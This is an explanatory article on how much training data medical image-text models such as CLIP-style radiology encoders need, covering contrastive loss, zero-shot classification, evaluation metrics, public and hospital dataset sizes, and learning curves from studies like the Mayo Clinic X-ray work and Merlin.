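# How much data medical vision-language models need: hospital datasets, web-scale pretraining and statistical guarantees

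## How image-text models learn and how they classify disease

A vision-language model is a neural network that learns from images paired with text about them. In medicine, the images are usually X-rays, scans or microscope slides, and the text is often a radiologist's or pathologist's report. The best-known vision-language model is OpenAI's CLIP, which Radford, Kim and colleagues describe in *Learning Transferable Visual Models From Natural Language Supervision* (2021). They trained it on 400 million images with text from the internet, after which it could sort pictures into categories without any labelled examples of those categories. A hospital that wants a similar model for diagnosis has far less data, often between 100,000 and 200,000 images with reports. In *How Much Data Is Enough?* (2025), brain imaging researcher Paul Thompson argues that this can be enough, provided that descriptions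 of diseases vary in only a few independent ways.

Whether 100,000 images are enough depends on what they are used for. They could be used to train a network, to fit a small classifier to a network that is already trained, or to check the result. The same number may be plenty for one of these tasks and far too few for another.

Radford and colleagues describe CLIP as a simplified version of ConVIRT, a 2020 system for medical images, and say the crucial difference was scale. ConVIRT's developers worked with 100,000 to 200,000 images, about as many as a hospital has today.

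### The contrastive loss

CLIP has two networks, an image encoder and a text encoder. The image encoder turns a picture into a list of numbers called an embedding, and the text encoder turns a caption or report into an embedding with the same number of entries. CLIP rescales each embedding to length one, which leaves only its direction. The agreement between an image and a text is the cosine of the angle between their embeddings, which is 1 if they point the same way, 0 if they are at right angles, and −1 if they point in opposite directions.

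Each training step takes a batch of N image-text pairs and forms all N × N combinations of an image with a text. It then adjusts both encoders to raise the cosine for the N true pairs and lower it for the rest. Radford and colleagues had first tried a network that predicted the caption word by word. It learned to recognise object categories three times more slowly than a simple model that predicted only which words occur. Replacing the simple model's word prediction with matching brought a further fourfold gain in efficiency.

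In symbols, let $z_i$ be the embedding of image $i$ and $t_j$ that of text $j$, both of length one. The score, or logit, of the combination is

$$s_{ij} = \frac{\langle z_i, t_j\rangle}{\tau},$$

where $\tau$ is the temperature, a number that sets how strongly differences in cosine count. CLIP's temperature started at 0.07, which multiplies every cosine by about 14. Training then adjusted it along with everything else, and the developers capped the multiplier at 100 to keep the process stable. A softmax converts the scores of one image into probabilities over the texts in the batch, and the loss for that image is the negative logarithm of the probability of its own text:

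$$p_i(j) = \frac{e^{s_{ij}}}{\sum_k e^{s_{ik}}}, \qquad \text{loss}_i = -\ln p_i(i).$$

The same calculation runs from each text to the images, and the contrastive loss is the average over both directions.

In a batch of four chest X-rays and their four reports, untrained encoders give all sixteen image-report pairs about the same score, so each report gets probability 1/4 for each image and the loss is ln 4 = 1.39. If training raises the logit of every true pair to 2 and leaves the others at 0, the right report gets probability e²/(e² + 3) = 0.71 and the loss falls to 0.34. A logit of 2 requires little agreement between image and text. It corresponds to a cosine similarity of 0.14 at a temperature of 0.07, or 0.02 with the multiplier at its cap of 100.

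The same probabilities determine how strongly each training step pushes the logits up or down. Gao, Kumar and colleagues (2026), in *Rethinking Contrastive Targets in Radiology Language-Image Pretraining*, write the push on each logit as its target (1 for the paired text, 0 for any other) minus its current probability. In the untrained batch of four, the true pair's logit is pushed up by 0.75 and each of the other three is pushed down by 0.25. Once the loss has fallen to 0.34, the pushes have shrunk to 0.29 and 0.10. Combinations that the encoders already tell apart contribute little, which is one reason CLIP's developers used batches of 32,768 pairs, which are more likely to include hard cases. With that batch size, an untrained model starts at a loss of ln 32,768 = 10.4, so a loss figure means little without the batch size. Every unpaired text has a target of 0, even if it is also true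 of the image, which seldom matters with web captions but often does with radiology reports.

### Zero-shot classification

This training does not include a diagnosis task. To get a diagnosis from the model, a developer writes a short text, called a prompt, for each possible answer, such as "pleural effusion" (fluid around the lungs) and "no pleural effusion". The text encoder embeds both prompts, the image encoder embeds a new X-ray, and the prompt with the higher cosine similarity to the X-ray is taken as the answer. This method, called zero-shot classification, uses no labelled examples of the task, only the image-text pairs from the original training. CLIP reached 76.2% accuracy this way on ImageNet, a standard collection of everyday photographs, without using any of its 1.28 million labelled training images. However, it did poorly on several specialised tasks, including finding tumour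 tissue in images of lymph nodes.

The wording of prompts affects accuracy. Radford and colleagues gained 1.3 points on ImageNet by writing "A photo of a" before each category name, and another 3.5 by averaging the embeddings of 80 differently worded prompts. A hospital could search for good wordings too, but it would have to compare them on images with known diagnoses. Akinwande, Jiang and colleagues (2023) point out in *Understanding prompt engineering may not require rethinking generalization* that the method is then no longer zero-shot, because labels were used to choose the words.

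The softmax used in training also converts the scores into probabilities, but these need careful interpretation because they depend on the multiplier applied to the scores, even when the encoders and image stay the same. Suppose an X-ray has a cosine of 0.30 with "pleural effusion" and 0.26 with "no pleural effusion". The probability of an effusion is 98% with a multiplier of 100, but 64% with CLIP's starting temperature, which corresponds to a multiplier of about 14.

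### Measuring a classifier

That example shows why a diagnostic model should be judged by more than one number. AUROC measures how well the model ranks patients. An AUROC of 0.9 means that if one patient with an effusion and one without are drawn at random, the patient with the effusion has the higher score 90% of the time. An AUROC of 0.5 is no better than guessing. With two prompts, changing the temperature doesn't change the order of the patients, so AUROC stays the same.

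Calibration is the agreement between stated probabilities and observed frequencies. If a model assigns a 20% probability of effusion to each of 500 X-rays, about 100 of those patients should have one. A model can rank patients well and still be poorly calibrated. *Performance evaluation of predictive AI models to support medical decisions* (Van Calster, Collins and colleagues, 2024) gives the example of dividing every probability from a cancer model by 100. This leaves the ranking, and therefore the AUROC, unchanged, but a woman at extremely high risk now appears to need no major surgery.

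Other measures require a cut-off score above which the model flags an X-ray. Suppose 100 of 1,000 X-rays show an effusion, and the model flags 150 X-rays, 80 of them correctly. Its sensitivity, the share of X-rays with an effusion that it flags, is 80%. Its positive predictive value, the share of flagged X-rays that show an effusion, is 53%. Its F1 score, the harmonic mean of the two, is 0.64.

F1 is common in machine learning but awkward in medicine because it depends on how common the disease is. Suppose the same classifier is used in a clinic where only 10 patients in 1,000 have an effusion, with the same sensitivity and false-alarm rate. It now flags 8 of the sick patients and 77 of the others, and F1 drops to 0.17, though the model separates the two groups as well as before. Van Calster and colleagues assessed 32 measures on two criteria: whether the correct probabilities get the best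 expected score, and whether the measure either ignores the consequences of errors entirely or weighs them properly. F1 was the only measure that failed both. F1 and AUROC can also move in opposite directions during training. In one training run by Gao and colleagues, AUROC fell from 0.773 to 0.754 between the best saved version and the last one, while F1 rose from 0.386 to 0.428.

### Adding a hospital's own data

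A hospital with labelled images, each marked as showing a disease or not, can do without prompts. The cheapest way is a linear probe. The image encoder stays fixed, and a simple classifier, usually logistic regression, learns from the labels how to weight the numbers in the embedding. For an embedding of 512 numbers and one disease, that means fitting 513 values, against some 151 million in a small version of CLIP. (Zero-shot classification produces a linear classifier as well, with weights from the text encoder instead of from labelled patients.)

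How much the labels add depends on what the encoder learned before. In *Can Generalist Vision Language Models (VLMs) Rival Specialist Medical VLMs?*, Zhong, Jin and colleagues (2025) tested models trained on general web data on CheXpert, a public collection of chest X-rays. The models' average zero-shot AUROC was 0.504, close to chance. With a linear probe, it rose to 0.845. The encoders had not changed, so their embeddings must already have carried a good deal of information about disease that zero-shot prompting did not extract. But the probe was trained on 223,414 labelled images, more than many hospitals own.

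Medical image-text pairs can partly replace labels. Google's MedSigLIP is a web-trained encoder that was trained further on 33 million medical pairs, mixed into the original web data. The *MedGemma Technical Report* (2025) gives its zero-shot AUROC as 0.844, averaged over 13 chest X-ray findings. This is nearly identical to the earlier figure, partly by coincidence because the test images differ, but it shows that pairs and labels can substitute for one another. Adding a probe to MedSigLIP did not help with invasive breast cancer, where training on medical pairs was already enough (AUROC was 0.933 zero-shot and 0.930 with the probe). For grading diabetic eye disease, the probe still raised AUROC from 0.759 to 0.857.

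Unlike a probe, fine-tuning uses the labels to train the image encoder too, either all of it or small add-on modules called adapters. *Beyond Classification* (2026) treats fine-tuning as a test of how well an encoder adapts to a task, whereas a probe tests what the fixed embedding already contains. Fine-tuning MedGemma, a Google model that answers in text and uses MedSigLIP as its image encoder, raised its F1 score (out of 100) from 59.7 to 71.5 for pneumothorax (air between the lung and chest wall) and from 32.8 to 94.5 on a set of tissue images. The gains are specific to the labelled task. *Scaling Down to Scale Up* (2025) found that on chest CT scans with 18 diseases, fine-tuning directly on the labels brought the largest improvement, while zero-shot detection improved only modestly.

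A hospital with many reports but few labels can also use continual pretraining, which takes an already trained model and keeps training it with the contrastive loss on the hospital's own image-report pairs. Many papers also call this fine-tuning. The hospital still has to choose a classification method afterwards. The extra training does not always help. In *Ultrasound Vision-Language Alignment via Contrastive Learning* (2026), all the ultrasound models trained this way did worse on breast images under a linear probe than BiomedCLIP, an existing model trained on figures and captions from biomedical articles. BiomedCLIP reached an AUROC of 0.952, while one of the strongest further-trained models reached 0.907.

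| Route to a diagnosis | What the hospital trains | What data it consumes |
|---|---|---|
| Zero-shot classification | Nothing | None, apart from a prompt for each class |
| Linear probe | A simple classifier on a fixed image encoder | Labelled images |
| Fine-tuning | The classifier and the image encoder, or adapters in it | Labelled images |
| Continual pretraining, then one of the above | The encoders, then as above | Image-text pairs, plus labels if a probe or fine-tuning follows |

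The amount of data needed therefore differs from row to row, and so do the units. A hospital with 150,000 reports and no labels can pretrain a model, but it cannot fit a probe until a person or program has turned the reports into labels.

### Training, fitting and testing

A single study may use data for three purposes: to train the encoder, to fit a classifier on top of it, and to test the result. Ilse, Sharma and colleagues (2025) kept these uses separate in *Data Scaling Laws for Radiology Foundation Models*, a study at the Mayo Clinic. They started from existing encoders and continued pretraining on between 30,000 and 3.5 million chest X-rays. For common findings, they then split two million labelled images, using three quarters to fit a classifier on the fixed encoder and the rest to test it. They report that 30,000 pretraining images were enough to beat the publicly available models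 on some tasks. That figure excludes the roughly 1.5 million labelled images used to fit the classifier and the hundreds of thousands of chest X-rays already used to train the starting encoders.

A GPT model extracted those labels from the reports, which made two million of them affordable without clinicians marking each image. Ilse and colleagues attribute some of their weak results to noisy labels.

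Small training sets reported in other studies also need to be considered alongside any earlier pretraining. Gao and colleagues trained on 60,000 X-rays with reports, but their image encoder had already been trained on general images and their text encoder on clinical notes. A hospital starting with untrained encoders could not expect the same results from 60,000 pairs.

Test data are usually the scarcest. The CheXpert comparison by Zhong and colleagues used 223,414 images for fitting and 234 for testing. If a disease affects one patient in twenty, a test set of that size holds about a dozen cases, and missing one lowers the measured sensitivity by about eight percentage points. Test patients must also be absent from the training data. The Mayo team therefore divided its data by patient, because one person may contribute several X-rays and a random division of images would put some patients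 in both sets. Even then, the test covers only the population the training data came from, which Van Calster and colleagues call internal validation. External validation uses patients from another place, period or setting, and a hospital that adopts someone else's model needs it before relying on the published figures.

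## How many pairs hospitals and the web supply

Radford and colleagues built their own training set for CLIP because the existing ones were too small. MS-COCO and Visual Genome, the hand-labelled collections that earlier researchers used, held only about 100,000 training photos each. Another collection held 100 million photos, but only 15 million of them had an English title or description. The team therefore searched for image-text pairs with 500,000 queries, took up to 20,000 pairs for each query, and collected 400 million pairs in total.

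Web collections have since grown much larger. *LAION-5B* (2022) describes an open collection of 5.85 billion pairs, 2.32 billion of them in English. Meta's MetaCLIP project turned CLIP's selection method into a published algorithm and used it to gather 2.5 billion English pairs. Chuang, Li and colleagues (2025), in *MetaCLIP 2*, extended the algorithm to more than 300 languages, partly because they expect English web data to run out soon. Another Meta group, Mishra, Lin and colleagues (2026), used posts from Facebook and Instagram in *Xray-Visual Models*. Their summary gives the size as over 15 billion pairs, and they report about 10 billion after filtering. Despite their name, the models have nothing to do with X-rays. The largest collection is Google DeepMind's WebLI-100B, with 100 billion pairs. Wang, Alabdulmohsin and colleagues (2025), in *Scaling Pre-training to One Hundred Billion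 Data for Vision Language Models*, trained on it with a variant of CLIP's method.

A model can process more pairs than its dataset contains, because training can go over the same pairs many times. The DeepMind team trained every model on 100 billion examples, drawn from 1, 10 or 100 billion distinct pairs, so training went over the smallest set 100 times. For their largest model, the zero-shot error on ImageNet fell from 29.6% with 1 billion distinct pairs to 25.6% with 10 billion and 24.9% with 100 billion. The last tenfold increase therefore helped very little on ordinary photographs, but it helped more on unusual material. When a mid-sized model had to identify where in the world photos of household life came from, accuracy rose from 35.9% with ten passes over 10 billion pairs to 41.7% with one pass over 100 billion.

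### Figures from medical papers

PubMed Central, a free archive of biomedical articles with captioned figures, is medicine's smaller counterpart to the web. Scientists have already published these figures, so no hospital has to release anything. In *BiomedCLIP*, Zhang, Xu and colleagues (2023) extracted 15,282,336 figure-caption pairs, which they named PMC-15M. In *BIOMEDICA*, Lozano, Sun and colleagues (2025) extracted 24,076,288 pairs from six million articles.

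Most of those 24 million pictures are no use for learning diagnosis. Lozano and colleagues classified 57% as plots and charts and only 17%, about 4 million, as microscopy or clinical images. In *MedPMC*, Kim, Kim and colleagues (2026) had people check a sample and found 19.7% medically relevant. The share for any one speciality is smaller. Zhang and colleagues estimate that PMC-15M contains no more radiology images than MIMIC-CXR, a single hospital's collection of 377,110 chest X-rays, so radiology would account for at most 2.5% of the 15 million.

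Kim and colleagues built MedPMC to clean this up. They used captions and the surrounding text to pick out 3.7 million candidate figures. Of these, 3.1 million had several panels, 9.2 on average, and software split them into 29 million pictures. A model then divided each caption among the panels. Discarding figures that did not have one caption part per panel left 12.5 million pairs, and removing non-medical panels left 7.3 million. The published total of 11 million matches these steps only if it includes the 3.7 million original figures, in which case one picture can appear both in a whole figure and as a panel. In a manual check, 95.3% of the images were medically relevant. A CLIP-style model trained on MedPMC beat the one trained on BIOMEDICA by 7.1 points of average zero-shot AUROC with fewer than half the pairs.

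In *ConceptCLIP*, Nie, He and colleagues (2025) built another set, of 23 million pairs, from the same archive. The four collections sum to 73 million pairs, but adding them together is a mistake because they draw on the same five or six million articles. The supply of new material is modest, at a little over one million medical pairs a year since 2020, according to Kim and colleagues.

### Hospital archives

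Most public collections with real clinical reports consist of chest X-rays. Researchers usually use MIMIC-CXR, which comes from Beth Israel Deaconess Medical Center in Boston. Johnson, Pollard and colleagues published its labelled version, *MIMIC-CXR-JPG*, in 2019. In *CheXpert Plus* (2024), Chambon, Delbrouck and colleagues added the reports to X-rays that Stanford had released five years earlier. *ReXGradient-160K* (2025) presents a third set, supplied by the private company Gradient Health. *RadEval* (2025), a framework for scoring machine-written reports, gives the size of that set as 160,000 image-report pairs from 79 US sites. The archive that Ilse and colleagues used at the Mayo Clinic is about ten times as large as any of these, but it is internal.

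Most CT collections are much smaller. Hamamci, Er and colleagues (2026) released CT-RATE, with 25,692 chest scans, in *Generalist foundation models from a multimodal dataset for 3D computed tomography*. *Merlin* (Blankemeier, Kumar and colleagues, 2024) describes a model for abdominal scans trained on 15,331. The exception is *RADAR*, another abdominal model, whose developers had more than 400,000 examinations.

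| Collection | Year | Size | Unit | Source of the count |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| WebLI-100B | 2025 | 100 billion | Web image-text pairs | Wang and colleagues (Google DeepMind) |
| Meta's social media set | 2026 | About 10 billion | Image-text pairs after filtering | Mishra and colleagues |
| LAION-5B | 2022 | 5.85 billion | Web image-text pairs | *LAION-5B* |
| CLIP's training set | 2021 | 400 million | Web image-text pairs | Radford and colleagues |
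| MedSigLIP's medical set | 2025 | 33 million | Medical image-text pairs of mixed kinds | MedGemma Technical Report |
| BIOMEDICA | 2025 | 24,076,288 | Figures with captions | Lozano and colleagues |
| PMC-15M | 2023 | 15,282,336 | Figures with captions | Zhang and colleagues |
| MedPMC | 2026 | 11 million | Figures and panels with captions | Kim and colleagues |
| Mayo Clinic | 2025 | About 4 million | Chest X-ray images (3.1 million studies) | Ilse and colleagues |
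| RADAR | Undated | Over 400,000 | Abdominal CT examinations | *RADAR* |
| MIMIC-CXR | 2019 | 377,110 | Chest X-ray images (65,379 patients) | Chambon and colleagues |
| CheXpert Plus | 2024 | 223,228 | Chest X-ray images (64,725 patients) | Chambon and colleagues |
| ReXGradient-160K | 2025 | 160,000 | Image-report pairs (109,487 patients) | *RadEval* |
| CT-RATE | 2026 | 25,692 | Chest CT scans (21,304 patients) | Hamamci and colleagues |
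| Merlin | 2024 | 15,331 | Abdominal CT scans used for training | Blankemeier and colleagues |

CLIP's training dataset is 2,000 times the size of a hospital dataset with 200,000 images and 100 times the size of the Mayo Clinic's. WebLI-100B is 500,000 times the size of the first and 25,000 times the size of the second.

At Stanford, Wang, Zhang and colleagues (2026) combined thirteen public X-ray sets in *A data- and compute-efficient chest X-ray foundation model beyond aggressive scaling* and got 1,235,004 pairs, still less than a third of what Mayo has on its own. Chambon and colleagues list one of the thirteen, ChestX-ray14, as having disease labels but no reports, so the text for its 112,120 images presumably came from the labels.

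The ratios also don't account for how many subjects the pairs have to cover. CLIP's 400 million pairs cover 500,000 queries, an average of 800 pairs per query. *PadChest* (Bustos, 2019) describes more than 160,000 chest X-rays from one Spanish hospital, with reports that mention 174 different radiographic findings, or about 920 images per finding. By this crude measure, the hospital has at least as much data per subject as CLIP. This fits Thompson's argument that descriptions of disease vary in only a few ways. But the average makes the hospital's coverage look better than it is, because CLIP's developers limited common subjects to 20,000 pairs each, while a hospital archive contains whatever conditions its patients had. In CheXpert Plus, for example, fluid around the lungs is marked present for 86,174 images and pneumonia for 6,042.

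### Images, slices, studies and patients

A chest X-ray study (one examination) may include front and side views that share a single report. Many patients also have more than one study. MIMIC-CXR's 377,110 images come from 227,835 studies of 65,379 people, an average of 3.5 studies and nearly six images per patient. *Automated Radiology Report Generation* (2024), a survey, describes repeat visits as an opportunity because a model can learn from them how a disease develops. For learning how a disease looks in different people, however, six images of one patient are less useful than one image from each of six patients.

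The choice of unit can reverse a ranking. MIMIC-CXR has 42% more reports than ReXGradient-160K but 40% fewer patients.

The differences become extreme with CT, because a scan is a stack of cross-sections called slices. Merlin's 15,331 training scans contain 6,387,231 slices, or about 417 per scan. Merlin's training set is larger than the Mayo Clinic's X-ray archive when counted in slices, but it has about two hundred times fewer examinations and only 15,331 reports to learn from.

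Developers can also create more pairs by splitting the text. RADAR's team divided each report by anatomy, matching the sentence on the liver, for example, with the liver in the scan. This turned 400,000 examinations into 15 million pairs, about 37 per examination, close to the 36 structures into which the project's published data files divide a scan. The division gives the model more precise information about which findings belong to which structure. But it adds no patients, and when only one organ is diseased, most of the new pairs presumably record that the others are normal. Web pair counts include the same kind of splitting. Mishra and colleagues split captions into sentences and paired the image with each one.

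### Report pairs and expert labels

Hospitals produce images and reports as a by-product of treatment, while expert labelling takes a clinician's time. Reports can't fully replace expert labels, because they often leave it unclear whether a disease is present. Software that reads the CheXpert Plus reports marked 6,042 images as positive for pneumonia, 2,806 as negative and 18,771 as uncertain. The other 195,843 images, 88% of the total, have reports that don't mention pneumonia. When Chambon and colleagues tested such software, they counted uncertain cases as positive and unmentioned ones as negative. Under that rule, 24,813 images in the archive count as positive for pneumonia, about four times as many as the software marked positive.

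Expert labels exist for a small fraction of these images. Chambon and colleagues had two human-labelled sets, of 1,000 and 500 samples, and in one of them the radiologists had labelled the reports without looking at the images. Only 154 samples labelled from images also had both of the report sections needed for the comparison. *Vision-Language Models for Medical Report Generation and Visual Question Answering* (2024) describes MS-CXR, which links findings to marked regions of MIMIC-CXR images. Two radiologists checked the links. MS-CXR has 1,162 pairs, about 0.3% of the number of images in MIMIC-CXR. Physicians labelled an unusually large share of PadChest's reports by hand, 27%, but they too were classifying reports rather than images.

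Researchers therefore compare models on small test sets. In the Stanford study that pooled thirteen collections, Wang and colleagues trained on up to 1.2 million pairs and tested on 500 images from CheXpert and 3,000 from VinDr-CXR, which radiologists labelled.

### From images to cases

The expected number of cases is the number of patients times the prevalence, which is the share of the hospital's imaged patients who have the disease. For 200,000 patients, the expected number is 200 at a prevalence of 1 in 1,000 and 20 at 1 in 10,000.

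But a hospital with 200,000 images has far fewer patients. If its patients average about 3.4 X-rays each, as in CheXpert Plus, the archive covers about 58,000 people and contains about 58 cases of the 1-in-1,000 disease. If the hospital splits its patients as the Mayo team did, with 80% for training, 10% for choosing settings and 10% for testing, it trains on about 46 cases and tests on about six, though by chance it could easily test on three or nine. To have 1,000 cases, it would need a million patients, fifteen times as many as MIMIC-CXR has.

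Ilse and colleagues don't give the number of patients behind Mayo's 3.1 million studies. If those patients return about as often as MIMIC-CXR's, there are roughly 890,000 of them, and a disease that affects one in 1,000 would have about 890 cases. Even at Mayo, then, a disease this rare has fewer cases than many machine learning tutorials have examples per category.

Public test sets are far too small for such a disease. A random sample of 500 patients contains half a case on average and has a 61% chance of containing none. A sample of 3,000 contains three cases on average.

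### Why clinical collections stay small

Images are plentiful. Blankemeier and colleagues cite over 85 million CT scans a year in the United States, so the country produces as many examinations in less than five years as CLIP had training pairs. About a quarter of the scans, some 21 million a year, are of the abdomen, and Merlin's training set is less than a thousandth of that abdominal total.

A single hospital produces only a small fraction of this. PadChest gives a rough rate for one hospital, which may not be typical. Its 109,931 studies date from January 2009 to December 2017, which is about 12,000 studies and 18,000 images a year. The hospital's output must have been higher, because Bustos's team left out images that were unreadable or of the wrong type. At the recorded rate, the hospital would need eleven years to collect 200,000 images. The 67,000 patients in PadChest would include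 about 67 cases of a disease that affects 1 in 1,000 patients, or seven or eight for each year of collecting.

Combining archives is the obvious remedy, but it is slow, mainly because of privacy. Before Stanford could release the CheXpert Plus reports, Chambon and colleagues had to find and replace almost a million pieces of personal information, about five per report. The Merlin team had people review 25,494 scans and their reports before publication. Mayo kept its data in-house but still used software to cover any identifying text or facial features with white boxes. Access to released datasets can also be restricted. Researchers need credentials and a signed data use agreement to use MIMIC-CXR, and they must sign a licence for ReXGradient-160K.

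Consent is a related difficulty, since patients had these images taken for their own care. Blankemeier and colleagues cite a view in medical ethics that hospitals may responsibly reuse data they already hold if future patients benefit. Hospitals that accept this view may still be unable to share their data, because Kim and colleagues describe clinical data as scattered across devices and health systems, each with its own rules and licences. CheXpert Plus, released in 2024, was only the second large English-language collection of radiology images with reports, and Chambon and colleagues say that training across institutions at scale had not been possible before it.

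Three-dimensional scans also bring technical problems. An abdominal CT can have more than 300 slices and a report of more than 300 words, while the standard open version of CLIP accepts at most 77 tokens (words or pieces of words). In Merlin's data, 21% of the findings sections exceed 512 tokens, so Merlin uses a text encoder made for long clinical documents. Hospitals often lack the computers to process such large files. Yet Merlin's training took about 160 hours on a single graphics card, which suggests that at this scale, getting the scans cleared for use is a bigger obstacle than processing them.

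## How accuracy grows with more medical data

Since extra scans are slow and costly to release, a hospital needs to know how much accuracy they would bring. Researchers describe this with a learning curve, which plots a model's performance against the number of training examples. Many learning curves roughly follow a power law:

$$\text{performance}(n) = a - \frac{b}{n^c}.$$

Here $n$ is the number of examples, $a$ is the ceiling that performance approaches, $b$ sets how far below that ceiling the curve starts, and $c$ sets how quickly the curve rises toward it.

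Suppose that AUROC equals a − bn^(−c), where n is the number of examples, a = 0.95, b = 1 and c = 0.5. The model reaches 0.85 with 100 examples, 0.90 with 400, 0.925 with 1,600 and 0.9375 with 6,400. Every fourfold increase in data halves the remaining distance to the ceiling of 0.95. Each 0.01 gain in AUROC takes an average of 60 additional examples over the first increase, 480 over the second and 3,840 over the third. Halving the distance takes 4 times as much data when c = 0.5, but 16 times as much when c = 0.25 and 1,024 times as much when c = 0.1.

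More data of the same kind cannot lift performance above the ceiling, although a better encoder can raise the ceiling itself. The ceiling is low if the labels are often wrong or the disease barely shows on an X-ray.

Some researchers leave out the ceiling and fit the simpler formula $\alpha n^k$. When $k$ is small, each tenfold increase in data adds nearly the same amount to the score, so the curve looks like a straight line if data size is on a logarithmic axis. The formula is convenient over a limited range, but with enough data it gives scores above 1, which are impossible.

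### Adding a hospital's X-rays to existing encoders

The September 2025 Mayo Clinic study by Ilse and colleagues, done with Microsoft, measured how much training on one hospital's X-rays improves two publicly available encoders. MedImageInsight learns like CLIP, from images paired with text or labels, and had already been trained on about 500,000 chest X-rays and 3.3 million other medical images. RAD-DINO uses no text. It trains one copy of a network, the student, to match the output of another copy, the teacher, when parts of the X-ray are missing or altered. It had already been trained on about 840,000 chest X-rays.

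The team continued pretraining both encoders on 30,000, 50,000, 100,000, 1 million and 3.5 million Mayo X-rays, with each set containing all the smaller ones. At each size, the two encoders trained for as long as each other on the same 32 graphics cards. The labelled images for fitting the classifiers were the same at every size. This makes the comparison between the two encoders fair, but differences between data sizes reflect both more data and more computing. Training took 20 minutes on 30,000 images and almost 41 hours on 3.5 million, about 120 times as long. The results at the two largest sizes also come from a single trained encoder of each type, whereas the team drew three random subsets at each smaller size.

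The measure for findings such as rib fractures was the area under the precision-recall curve (AUPRC), which is roughly the average positive predictive value over all levels of sensitivity. Random guessing gives an AUPRC equal to the prevalence of the finding, so the baseline for rare findings is close to zero.

Averaged over 19 findings and the category "no finding", AUPRC followed $0.447\,n^{0.012}$ for MedImageInsight and $0.466\,n^{0.004}$ for RAD-DINO. Ten times as much data therefore raised the score by only 2.8% for MedImageInsight and 0.9% for RAD-DINO. For a hospital that expanded its archive from 100,000 to 200,000 X-rays, the MedImageInsight curve predicts a gain of about 0.4 points on a scale of 0 to 100. Using all 3.5 million X-rays raised that encoder's score from 50.3 to 52.8. If the curve continued, reaching 55 would require about 30 times as many, or roughly 100 million. Ilse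 and colleagues conclude that raising the average much further may take billions of examples, and they recommend looking for cases that models handle badly instead of simply collecting more.

Some findings improved more than the average. With all the Mayo data, MedImageInsight improved from 45.1 to 51.8 on rib fractures and from 76.8 to 81.6 on pneumothorax, but only from 73.6 to 74.9 on atelectasis (collapsed lung tissue). Its score on enlarged lymph nodes, which appear on one X-ray in 290, rose from 16.3 to 20.2, which is a large relative gain but still a poor result.

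The number of local X-rays needed to beat the downloaded version of the same encoder also depended on the task:

| Task | Local X-rays needed to beat the downloaded encoder |
|---|---|
| Rib fracture | 30,000 (MedImageInsight); 100,000 (RAD-DINO) |
| Average over all findings | 100,000 |
| Presence of tubes and lines | 100,000; about 50,000 for MedImageInsight with tube labels |
| Findings on VinDr-CXR, a public collection | Over 100,000 (MedImageInsight); RAD-DINO got worse |
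| Misplaced tubes in machine-written reports | 100,000 (RAD-DINO); over 1 million (MedImageInsight) |
| Findings in machine-written reports | 1 million or more |

The figure of 30,000 in the paper's abstract is therefore the most favourable case. A hospital with 100,000 X-rays could still expect a better encoder for its own patients, provided it also had enough labels to fit the classifiers. On VinDr-CXR, RAD-DINO fell from 60.2 to 57.7 after training on all 3.5 million Mayo images. According to the paper, the new training may have overwritten features that had suited those patients better. The VinDr test had only about 900 images, so the size of the drop is uncertain, but more training data can lower accuracy when the test patients come from somewhere else.

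The team also tried adding structured labels by having GPT-4o list the tubes and lines mentioned in each report, such as a feeding tube or a chest drain. MedImageInsight then trained on each of these X-rays twice per pass, once with its report and once with its list. The average for findings barely changed (52.8 without the lists and 52.7 with them), but results on some tube tasks improved. The largest error in tracing feeding tubes fell from 58.9 to 49.8, and F1 for misplaced tubes in written reports rose from 33.2 to 37.2. But no method was significantly better than the others on the average for tube presence.

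Ilse and colleagues attribute the gains to the fact that reports often describe tubes briefly or leave them out. That can't be the whole explanation, because GPT-4o took the labels from the same reports and could not list a tube that a report omitted. The labels more likely help because they isolate a fact that the full report mentions among many others. If so, a hospital can get more out of its existing archive without collecting data from new patients.

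The study includes no run in which hospital data replace the earlier training, so it does not show what a hospital could achieve with its own X-rays alone.

### Starting with less: Merlin and RADAR

Merlin, the abdominal CT model, comes closer to that situation. Its image encoder started with weights trained on ImageNet's everyday photographs and its text encoder with weights trained on clinical documents, so neither had learned to match scans with reports. Blankemeier and colleagues trained versions on 1%, 10%, 20%, 40% and 100% of the 15,331 scans, together with the diagnosis codes from each hospital visit. The zero-shot F1 score, averaged over 30 findings, followed $0.458\,n^{0.0524}$, a rise of about 13% for every tenfold increase in scans. This is much steeper than the Mayo curves. The exponents aren't strictly comparable because the measures differ, but one would expect a model with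 no earlier training on CT to gain more from its first few thousand scans.

The formula shouldn't be extrapolated far beyond those scans, because it reaches a perfect F1 of 1 at about three million, a seventh of the abdominal CTs US hospitals perform in a year. A second curve, for the AUROC on 692 diagnoses, reaches 1 at about 425,000 scans. How much more data seems to help also depends on the measure. On the same diagnoses, using ten times as many scans raised AUROC by 14% and AUPRC by 73%.

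To measure how much the photographs contributed, the team trained another version of Merlin whose image encoder started from random weights. This version reached an F1 of 0.698, compared with 0.741 for the standard version. Most of Merlin's ability therefore seems to come from the hospital's scans and records. This is probably the best evidence in these studies that a small clinical dataset can replace web images.

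However, the F1 scores depend on how common each finding is among the cases tested. The test had equal numbers of positive and negative cases for each finding, so a classifier that flagged every scan would score 0.67. A classifier that scores 0.74 on this test could drop to about 0.22 if only one patient in twenty had the finding.

Merlin scored 0.741 without labels in zero-shot classification, while a supervised model scored 0.641 with all the training data and 0.577 with a tenth of it. The supervised model was a linear probe on Merlin's own fixed image encoder, so both methods relied on the same pretraining with all 15,331 scans and reports. The comparison therefore shows that text prompts extracted diagnoses from the embeddings better than a newly fitted classifier did. It doesn't show that training on reports works better than training on labels.

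This result may not generalise. The labels came from automatic parsing of reports, and the probe made only ten passes over the data at a low learning rate, so more training might have improved it. Blankemeier and colleagues describe balancing positive and negative cases for the zero-shot test but not for the probe, and a different balance alone would change F1. The general web models that Zhong and colleagues tested on chest X-rays did far better with a probe than with prompts. The text encoder probably explains the difference, since Merlin's had learned how radiologists describe CT findings and the web models' had not.

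The same pretraining clearly helped when labels were scarce. The team fine-tuned Merlin to predict which patients would develop one of six chronic diseases, such as diabetes or osteoporosis, within five years. With 9 to 20 positive patients per disease, it reached an average AUROC of 0.71. A network pretrained on ImageNet photographs needed all the available positive patients, 68 to 136 per disease, to do as well. Pretraining on 15,331 scans with reports and diagnosis codes therefore reduced the number of labels needed for this task by about nine tenths.

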